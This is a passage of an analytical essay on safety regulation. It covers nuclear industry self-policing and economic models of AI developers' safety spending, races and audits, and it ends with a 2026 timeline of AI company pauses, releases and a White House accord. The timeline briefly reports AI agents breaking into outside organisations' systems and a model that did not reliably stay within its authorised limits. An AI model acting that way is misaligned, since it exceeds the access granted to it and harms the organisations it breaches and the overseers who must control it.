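US plants became more reliable after Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by Paul David and others, which found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell faster after the accident than before. Plants that had been at the highest risk improved the most. Between 1995 and 2004, INPO's own index of safety and performance almost doubled.

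It is harder to show that INPO caused this, because every operator joined and there is no comparison group. Taylor and Wolak give several other possible causes:

| Explanation | When it began | How it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter oversight by the NRC | After Three Mile Island | Government inspectors demanded changes |
| Payment for output | Late 1980s | Owners earned more when plants ran without interruption |
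| Fewer, larger operators | Mostly from the 1990s | Skilled companies took over more plants |
| Wholesale electricity markets | 1990s | A shutdown meant lost sales at market prices |

The last two came too late to explain the improvement in the early 1980s. The effects of the NRC's reforms are harder to separate from those of INPO's work, because both followed the same accident. The improvement at the worst plants fits the idea that INPO embarrassed them, but the NRC would have concentrated on those plants too. Plants with an unusually bad record also tend to improve partly by chance.

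More recent evidence suggests that government inspectors do make a difference. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that doubling the experience of a plant's inspectors raised the staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small, but it came from inspectors' experience alone.

Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. An owner can keep a plant running by fixing faults early, or by refusing to stop when something looks wrong. Taylor and Wolak worry that wholesale markets encourage owners to refuse. A 1,000-megawatt reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. At a typical price of $55, it earns $40,000 an hour above that cost. At $3,000, which prices in Texas reached in the summer of 2011, it earns almost $3 million an hour above cost, and its owner would be very reluctant to shut it for a safety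 check.

Something like this happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid in one place, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had wanted the plant to stop for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February. The agency's inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to spare the owner financial harm. The NRC's chairman disputed this, saying there were adequate technical grounds for the delay, ProPublica reported. INPO's visits hadn't prevented the damage either.

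### Why other industries haven't copied INPO

After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in 2010, a national commission recommended that oil companies set up a body like INPO. Morse stresses in *BP Deepwater Horizon* that the commission wanted this body to supplement government regulation. Ellis doubts that other industries can reproduce INPO. Nuclear operators mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had few trade secrets, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers.

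The comparison with Boeing and Volkswagen supports him:

| | Boeing | Volkswagen | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Boeing employees who represented the FAA | Volkswagen, with some retests by regulators | Other operators, plus NRC inspectors |
| What the regulator could see | Boeing's documents and tests, but not the full risk of MCAS | Results in a laboratory | The plant itself |
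| What competition demanded | A new model soon, with little pilot training | A cheap and economical diesel | Little, until wholesale markets arrived |
| Effect of an accident or scandal on rivals | Airbus gained customers | Other German brands lost some sales | All operators could face stricter rules or closure |

Nuclear power had the advantage in every row, so the cases can't show which difference mattered most. The last row is the most distinctive. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that the growth of nuclear power slowed sharply after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, especially in democracies. An American operator could lose business because of an accident at a Soviet reactor. Airlines and passengers had no equally good substitute for aircraft, and governments were never likely to ban all aircraft.

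A shared danger isn't enough to make firms police themselves. German carmakers had a common reputation to protect, but they also all stood to gain from cheaper exhaust systems, and customers couldn't see the difference. Nuclear operators could have similarly agreed to hide their faults, but they would have been less likely to succeed because government inspectors were on site and a serious accident would be impossible to hide.

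### Political spending and inspections

Some studies of influence avoid the problem of relying on famous cases by following many firms, most of which never had a scandal. One of these, *Flexing Muscle* (Gordon and Hafer, 2005), covers the same industry as INPO and compares inspections at 63 privately operated nuclear plants with their parent companies' political spending.

They argue that a company can use political spending to show regulators that it is willing to fight. Suppose an inspection costs the agency 2 and has a 50% chance of finding a violation, and correcting the violation is worth 10. The inspection is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If the company would take its complaint to Congress, and the fight would cost the agency 8, the inspection is worth only 0.5 × (10 − 8) − 2 = −1, so the agency does not inspect.

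The company can then be less careful without prompting an inspection. Even if the chance of finding a violation rises to 90%, the inspection is worth 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. The agency may know that the company has become careless and still decide not to inspect.

Gordon and Hafer's full model predicts that large donors comply less than small ones but face less monitoring, and their data strongly support this. The model also predicts that firms with publicly visible problems will cut their political spending, but they found only qualified support for this. The first result resembles the leniency towards American banks that lobbied. But it concerns compliance and inspections, and a plant can break many minor rules without much risk of a meltdown.

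*Power Play*, an analysis of electric utilities' campaign contributions, notes that sceptics see no benefit to the firms that contribute. If the sceptics are right, the donors in Gordon and Hafer's data may have differed from other companies in some way that also affected inspections.

### Deaths at politically connected firms

The clearest evidence that political influence can lead to deaths comes from China. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied publicly traded companies in dangerous industries such as coal mining, chemicals and construction. They called a firm connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor or vice-mayor in the firm's city, or had held a post of at least that rank at a higher level of government. Between 2008 and 2013, 1,332 workers died in accidents at the companies they studied.

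| | Connected | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 workers each year, all firms | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| *Firms that gained or lost a connection:* | | |
| Chance of a reported major safety violation in a year without deaths | 0% | 4.6% |
| The same in a year with deaths | 16% | 15.8% |
| Chance of a fine for pollution in a given year | 7.1% | 17% |

Connected firms were larger, and the state owned more of their shares. After allowing for these and other differences, Fisman and Wang estimated that connections added about 0.05 deaths per 1,000 workers each year. In a firm with 10,000 workers, that is one extra death every two years. This increase makes the death rate at connected firms two to three times that at unconnected ones. An earlier draft, Fisman and Wang (2013), put the ratio at five.

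The result held when the authors compared the same firm in years with and without a connected executive, so lasting differences between firms can't explain it. But a firm might hire a former official because it is about to expand into more dangerous work, and the authors advise some caution for reasons like this. Connected firms might also find it easier to hide deaths, but then the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

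Fisman and Wang think connections protected firms from inspections before an accident but not from punishment afterwards. The violation figures fit this explanation. The 4.6-point gap in years without deaths is weak evidence, because chance alone could produce a gap that large about 11% of the time. Share prices also fit the explanation. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, connected firms lost about 8% of their value relative to unconnected firms, as if investors expected the protection to end.

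The executives had less to fear from a fatal accident than the shareholders did. Connected executives often left after one, but in 19 of the 26 cases that Fisman and Wang traced, they moved to senior jobs at other companies. An executive who expects to find another senior job has less reason to spend the firm's money on safety.

Some Chinese provinces instead adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, under which local officials could be promoted only if their area met its safety targets. Death rates then fell, mostly at connected firms. But those firms also received fewer fines for pollution after the change. Fisman and Wang suspect that the firms had started to use their influence to avoid environmental rules, which the targets didn't cover, though the firms may have polluted less.

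## What do economic models of AI developers predict?

Researchers don't yet have decades of inspection and accident records for AI developers, as they did for banks and chemical plants, so most economic work on AI developers is theoretical. Some of it covers developers that share safety work with the companies that buy their models, and most of the rest covers developers racing each other to a valuable breakthrough.

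### How a weak rule can lower safety

Many AI products involve two companies. A developer trains a general-purpose model, such as one of those behind ChatGPT, and tests it for general use. A specialist, such as a medical software firm, might then adapt it to summarise doctors' notes and make it safe for clinics.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both companies. Events run in this order:

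1. The regulator announces the floors.
2. The companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much safety to build into its model.
4. The specialist adds more and sells the product.

Either company can walk away, in which case neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the final level of safety, and a company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the product earns 2 per unit of safety and the companies share this equally. Then:

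developer's profit = final safety − (safety the developer adds)²

specialist's profit = final safety − (safety the specialist adds)²

Without rules, each company adds 0.5 to safety, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. Final safety is 1.0, and each company earns 0.75.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.9, which it already exceeded. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist will supply all 0.9 itself, because it can still make a profit of 0.09. The developer therefore does no safety work, since it earns 0.9 instead of 0.75, and final safety falls to 0.9.

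Without the floor, the specialist adds 0.5 whatever the developer does, so the developer loses revenue whenever it does less. With the floor, the specialist has to make up any shortfall below 0.9. The developer's first cuts lower final safety from 1.0 to 0.9, but further cuts, even to zero, don't reduce it any more. Laufer's article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks.

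Other floors have different effects in the same example:

| Floor on the developer | Floor on the finished product | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
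| None | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A floor of 0.5 on the developer restores final safety to 1.0, but a floor of 0.2 doesn't, because the developer still prefers to do the minimum. The floor would have to be about 0.39 to change that. A later abstract of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* accordingly extends the warning to rules that fall "predominantly" on specialists. The European Union's AI Act regulates both developers and specialists, so whether it could backfire this way depends on how strict its requirements for developers are.

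If the developer has no floor, any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 on the finished product backfires. Safety falls most, by almost a quarter, when the floor is just above 0.75. A floor above 1.0 backfires only if it is so high that the companies give up on the product, which here happens above 4.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist backfires in every game of this form, as long as both companies get part of the revenue. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the developer gets a larger share. In the example, floors from about 0.63 to 1.0 would backfire if the developer took three-quarters of the revenue, but only those from 0.875 to 1.0 would if it took a quarter.

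They also simulate a version in which the companies choose both safety and performance. In one case, a single developer supplies three specialists in different markets. A floor on the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three markets, as well as total safety across all three.

### Why companies might want the rule

The last two rows of the table show that well-chosen floors on both companies can raise safety and both companies' profits. The companies can't achieve this by themselves, because if they agreed to add 1.0 each, the specialist would earn more by waiting for the developer to add its 1.0 and then adding only 0.5. The developer can foresee this, so it has little reason to keep the agreement. A legal floor makes the agreement binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies call for regulation.

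But the developer earns even more when the rule applies only to the specialist. It earns 1.19 with a safety floor of 1.2 on the finished product alone, compared with 0.84 when it must also meet a floor of 0.6. Final safety is the same in both cases, so the developer gains at the specialist's expense. With a floor of 0.9 on the finished product alone, the developer gains while safety falls. A developer's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is good.

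In the example, the specialist has no alternative. If it could earn more than about 0.64 elsewhere, perhaps by buying from another developer, it would refuse to do nearly all the work and the floor of 0.9 would no longer backfire. Burnat and Davidson similarly found that a vendor takes more care when its customers can leave.

The regulator in this model also measures safety perfectly, so companies can't hide anything, and customers pay more for a safer product. The developer cuts back on safety openly because the law makes another company responsible for the result, so its behaviour is not proxy compliance.

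### A model in which floors don't backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about a similar supply chain. A developer sells access to its model to several competing companies. The companies might be travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot and lose customers' trust when it gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer does its safety work first and then negotiates a fee with each company. The companies then do more safety work and compete for customers.

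Floors never lower safety in this model, whether they apply to the developer or to the agencies. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler cost function and to the fact that they don't model competition and bargaining directly.

The costs determine what the agencies do without a rule. Suppose each agency finds it profitable to bring safety up to 10. If the developer supplies 4, the agency adds 6, and if the developer supplies 2, the agency adds 8. Because the agencies already make up any shortfall below 10, a legal floor of 9 gives the developer no new reason to cut back. In the earlier example, by contrast, the specialist added 0.5 whatever the developer did, until the law made it add more.

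A floor of 12 would force the agencies to do more safety work than they wanted. The developer still wouldn't do less, because it negotiates its fee after finishing its own safety work, and an agency that has to do most of the work itself will pay less for the model.

Setting the fee this way is also enough to stop the floor from backfiring in the earlier example. Suppose the specialist keeps all the revenue and pays the developer a fixed fee, agreed after the developer's work, that splits the specialist's profit equally. Without rules, the developer adds 0.5 and the specialist adds 1.0, so final safety is 1.5. With a floor of 1.4 on the finished product, the developer would receive a fee of only 0.42 for doing nothing. Adding 0.5 raises its fee to 1.0, which leaves it 0.75 after its costs, so it keeps doing the work.

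A weak rule on specialists is therefore more likely to backfire when their contracts give the developer the same share of the revenue whether or not its own model is safe. Neither paper tests its predictions with data on real contracts, so we don't know which one describes the AI industry better.

Tsoy also finds that the developer may do too little safety work even without a floor. Suppose more testing would cost the developer 2 and save ten agencies 0.3 each. The agencies would save 3 in total, but if the developer could recover only half of that through higher fees, it would gain 1.5 and skip the testing. When the developer charges a fixed subscription and the agencies still do some of the safety work, his formulas give:

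developer's safety work ÷ level that maximises the industry's profit = *φ*^(1/(1 − *ρ*))

Here *φ* is the developer's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and *ρ* measures how well its safety training carries over to the agencies' tasks. If both are 0.5, the developer does a quarter of the work that would be best for the industry.

By contrast, each agency tends to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers the agency's costs and lets it take business from its rivals. This extra spending may still be good for customers.

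Tsoy's results apply to errors that become steadily rarer with more safety training, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice. He leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that audits work perfectly, so his model doesn't show that a weak floor would be harmless where the main danger is a rare disaster or a developer that can deceive its auditors.

### When skipping safety wins a race

Developers also compete with each other, and safety work can slow them down. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize, such as dominance of a new market. A careful developer moves at speed 1 and pays a small cost for safety. A careless one moves at a higher speed, *s*, but if it wins, a disaster may destroy everything it has gained.

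The table shows average earnings per round under the model's formulas, assuming a speed of 1.5 for the careless developer and a prize worth 100 per round of a careful race. It leaves out the small cost of safety and the developers' income during the race.

| Chance of disaster | Each, if both are careful | Each, if both are careless | A careless developer against a careful one | A careful developer against a careless one |
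|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

At a 20% chance of disaster, the developers earn more if both skip safety, because they reach the prize sooner. At 60%, they would be better off if both were careful, but each does better by skipping safety whatever its rival does. At 90%, a developer with a careful rival does better by being careful too.

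Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whoever is more successful. Carelessness then tends to spread if it earns more on average against a mix of careful and careless rivals. This gives two thresholds:

- Below a disaster risk of 1 − 1/*s*, the developers earn more in total by skipping safety.
- Above a disaster risk of 1 − 1/(3*s*), careful behaviour spreads without any regulation.

When *s* is 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers skip safety even though they would all earn more if nobody skipped it.

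A penalty for every developer that skips safety would help in this middle range. But below 33%, the penalty would make developers careful, which would lower their earnings from 60 to 50. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation and point out that a government may not know how risky a new technology is until companies have widely adopted it.

Their argument against blanket penalties counts only the developers' payoffs. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), which builds on the same model, explicitly defines what society prefers as whatever gives the companies the highest total payoff. If a disaster would also hurt the public, then at a 20% chance of disaster, careful development would be better overall if the public harm were more than about two-thirds of the value of the prize. An AI disaster could easily do that much harm, so the case for letting developers take "low" risks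 depends on how much damage they could do to others.

### Pledges with and without penalties

Han and colleagues propose that developers choose whether to sign a safety pledge before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs and then skips safety faces a penalty, but one that refuses to sign doesn't.

In the table's 60% case, two developers that sign and keep their word earn 50 each. If one refuses, the other no longer has a reason to be careful, so both skip safety and earn 30 each. Each does better by signing. In the 20% case, they earn 60 each by refusing and 50 by signing, so they refuse. The government doesn't need to know the risk, provided the developers do.

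Without a penalty, the pledge would achieve nothing in the 60% case. A developer could sign, wait for its rival to be careful, skip safety and earn 60 instead of 50. Its rival would expect this and wouldn't be careful either.

The penalty also has to hurt the cheat much more than the developer that enforces it. In the model, a developer punishes a cheat by slowing it down, perhaps by damaging its reputation, but loses some of its own speed too. Suppose it gives up 0.3 to slow the cheat by 1.0. The honest developer then moves at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5, so the honest developer wins. If it has to give up 1.0 as well, it stops completely while the cheat keeps moving. Han and colleagues found that cheats could survive when punishing them slowed the honest developer this much. An outside body such as the European Union could impose the penalties instead, which worked about as well in their simulations.

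This agrees with Glachant's point that firms may sign any promise they can break with little consequence. It may also explain why Responsible Care, which never expelled a member for falling short, achieved so little at first. But outside audits didn't clearly help either, and a penalty for breaking a pledge helps only if the pledge requires something that reduces harm.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another model, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In it, if one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its rivals should slow down too, because they have less need to hurry and would also suffer in a catastrophe. An ordinary press release probably wouldn't be credible enough.

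They also found that developers devote a smaller share of their resources to safety as the number of competitors grows. In some circumstances, companies keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. Such companies might sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down but refuse to slow down alone.

### People who played the race

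*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the race model in a laboratory. Pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more right away, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

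Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

The opponent's previous choice mattered more. In the fullest versions of the analysis, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe development in the next round by 80% to 90%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risk, but the evidence is weaker, since the effect of race position was barely significant in one version and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

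If developers behave like these players, a higher penalty may have little effect once a rival has started to cut corners. But the players were individuals in a short game, and setbacks hurt only the players themselves. A company has lawyers and a board, and it may have much more to lose.

### Paying private regulators

A government may not have enough experts to check the most advanced AI systems. One proposal is to make AI companies hire government-licensed private regulators, which would compete to find better ways of testing. Bova and colleagues examine how the government should pay these regulators.

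In their model, a private regulator can spend 1 on good tools and staff, which give it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, or spend nothing and catch nobody. The companies can see which it has chosen. The government can pay in one of two ways:

- a bounty of 1.2, which the regulator receives only when it catches an unsafe company
- a "vigilant" payment of 1.2, which the regulator receives unless the government finds that it missed an unsafe company

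The regulator's profit depends on how the companies behave:

| What the companies do | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant payment, good tools | Vigilant payment, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only if the regulator has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. If the regulator buys good tools, the companies become careful, and the regulator loses money because it has nobody to catch. So it doesn't buy the tools, and the companies go back to skipping safety. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because the regulator would still earn nothing when the companies were careful.

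With the vigilant payment, the regulator earns 0.2 by deterring unsafe behaviour and nothing by ignoring it, so it buys the tools. The arrangement is not completely stable. If companies are careful whatever the regulator does, the regulator can earn 1.2 by doing nothing, and standards may slip. If companies are always careless, even a regulator with good tools fails to catch them too often to break even. In the simulations, vigilant payments reduced unsafe behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

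The government also has to find out when a private regulator has missed something, so Bova and colleagues accept that it would still need to monitor the industry closely. A regulator's failures are harder to detect when the risk is a rare disaster rather than a common fault, since a bad regulator could collect its payments for years before anything went wrong. Their model also assigns companies to regulators, so it can't show what would happen if companies chose the most lenient one.

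### Can a developer change the chance of regulation?

In these models of supply chains, races and private regulators, the government fixes the rules or payments before the developers act, so a developer can respond to a rule but can't make one less likely by holding back. The older models of pre-emption, such as those of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, are mainly about firms that hold back to make rules less likely.

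Few models, if any, seem to apply this idea to AI developers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that researchers have rarely tried to quantify the effects of proposed AI regulations, and that existing models focus largely on winner-take-all arms races. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) comes closer to the older models. In its game, a regulator either trusts developers to regulate themselves or requires verification before release, while commentators decide whether to spend resources checking the developers' claims.

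A simple extension of the race shows why this matters. Take the case with a 60% chance of disaster, and suppose a crackdown would wipe out a developer's earnings. The chance of a crackdown is 10% if officials believe both developers are careful and 30% if they see either one skipping safety. A developer with a careful rival can expect to earn:

- 0.9 × 50 = 45 if it is careful too
- 0.7 × 60 = 42 if it openly skips safety
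- 0.9 × 60 = 54 if it skips safety but still looks careful

The threat of a crackdown makes openly skipping safety unprofitable, as long as the rival is careful. If the chance of a crackdown were 30% whatever the developers did, being careful would earn only 35 and the threat would deter neither developer. The threat works only if that chance depends on what the developers do, which is the same condition that determined whether a pivotal firm would wait or launch early.

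But a developer that can fool officials does best by skipping safety, because it wins the race more often and faces no greater threat of a crackdown. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI companies might have considerable room to manipulate the information they share, much as financial firms tend to game stress tests. It leaves open when to inspect and what to look for. Burnat and Davidson model a vendor whose safety work the regulator can't see, but they don't let its conduct affect the chance of a new law. A model of the moral hazard in AI developers' dealings with regulators would need to include both hidden safety work and the effect of a developer's conduct on the chance of a new law.

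## What have AI companies done under the threat of regulation?

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on product safety, system security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023), which also said that the administration was moving "urgently on regulatory action". Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

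The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, the federal limits on them are still mostly voluntary promises.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the eight commitments. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described.

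OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83%, or 25 points out of 30. The average was 52%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Scores on single indicators varied even more:

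| What the company had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 7 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its safety testing covers every risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority | 2 |
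| It helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies have commercial reasons to advertise what their models can do, and joining a forum takes little money or effort. Most of the indicators that few companies met would have required them to spend more or give outsiders access.

These scores, however, measure disclosure, not safety. A zero for protecting weights could mean that a company had poor security, that it had good security and kept the details from thieves, or that it develops few models and so has few weights to protect. A company with 15 points could match OpenAI's score by publishing evidence of ten things it already did, without making anything safer.

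Some points also mean very little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the scores. They awarded about half of all possible points, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about 50% of the time. The team blamed much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as a general promise to advance privacy.

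The study doesn't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 42.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business, which would be another case of the selection problem. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they did differently because of it.

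### Restraint and expansion in 2026

A decision to pause training or withhold a product is better evidence of restraint than a published document, because the company gives up more. Companies made several such decisions in 2026, but the year began with a move away from restraint.

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the logic of the race models, in which a careful developer loses to a careless one. But if every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause in a close race, however dangerous the technology became.

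In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations. Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

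OpenAI went further in late September, pausing all other training of its most capable models and any testing or use that let them operate software tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

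AI companies kept releasing new models in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters. AFP reported that OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but Axios noted that only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities. 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first.

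The companies also asked for rules, as in the request covered by Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate the pace of development. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge, according to the news agency ANI.

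| Date in 2026 | Restraint | Expansion or looser limits | Dealings with government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | | Anthropic's new policy, without the unconditional pause pledge, takes effect | |
| June | | | The US government makes Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks |
| 4 August | | | Leading companies meet at the White House about a voluntary framework |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest run | OpenAI restarts that run on 28 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
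| 31 August | Anthropic announces that it has paused riskier training | | |
| 1 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 | |
| 3 September | OpenAI limits access to Astra's hacking abilities | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra | |
| 9 September | | | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules |
| 12 September | | | Amodei calls for a slower pace |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | |
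| 25 September | OpenAI has paused training of its most capable models by this date | | |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | | |
| 29 September | | | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 30 September | Google restricts early access to its new model | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon | |
| October | | | Anthropic circulates a draft federal bill |

The same company often showed restraint and expanded within days. OpenAI began to release Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace, though the two may be consistent, since he wanted companies to slow down together.

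A company that pauses training can also keep selling its existing models. If the use of those models quadruples every year, as it had at Google, it grows by more than 5% in two weeks.

### The wording of the accord

The September accord says that companies "should" have four layers of controls, and its signatories committed their own companies to adopting them whether or not they become law. Accounts differ on how strictly the accord binds the companies. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reported that each firm must establish the four layers, while the blog AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout.

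The National Law Review goes through the four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
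4. An independent committee of the board reads the reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The text doesn't set a maximum level of risk for a model, so a company could pass its audit with controls that worked as designed, even if the design allowed a lot of risk. Responsible Care's audits had the same limitation and no clear effect on emissions.

The accord also contains no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. It doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor, how they should test a model or whether anyone should publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government won't appoint a common auditor. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticised the lack of any check on the auditors as a loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably gain from stricter qualifications.

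| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Main content | Safety testing, sharing information, security, public reporting and research | Internal controls and three layers of checks on them |
| Who checks | Nobody | An auditor that the company chooses |
| Public reports | Promised, on models' capabilities and safety | Not required |
| Legal penalty | None | None |
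| Future law | The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations replaced them | "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" |

The accord therefore improves on the 2023 commitments by adding auditors, but it gives the public less to read. If the reports stay private, researchers won't be able to repeat Wang and colleagues' scoring.

Fewer companies signed this time. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, or the executives of Palantir, a data analysis company. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had made the 2023 commitments. If the accord makes new laws less likely, they will benefit without having promised anything under it.

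The original text had no deadlines, but officials and the signatories agreed on some in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, form an internal team, and announce how it will put its controls in place. The wording for the board committee is weaker. CNA reported that the companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027. The White House's statement didn't name any auditors.

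### Investigations and bills after the accord

Other officials still pursued the companies after they signed the accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the subpoenas, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News. The agency wants marketing materials and documents about the safety incidents and the companies' safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The day before, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

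The request for marketing materials could make it riskier for companies to break voluntary promises, even those that carry no penalty of their own. If a company tells customers that it follows certain safeguards and then doesn't, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive. Companies might respond by keeping their promises, or by making vaguer ones.

According to AI Central, the FTC also plans to demand testimony from METR, a non-profit that examined several of the incidents. This could make companies warier of inviting outside investigators, because a regulator may obtain what the investigators find.

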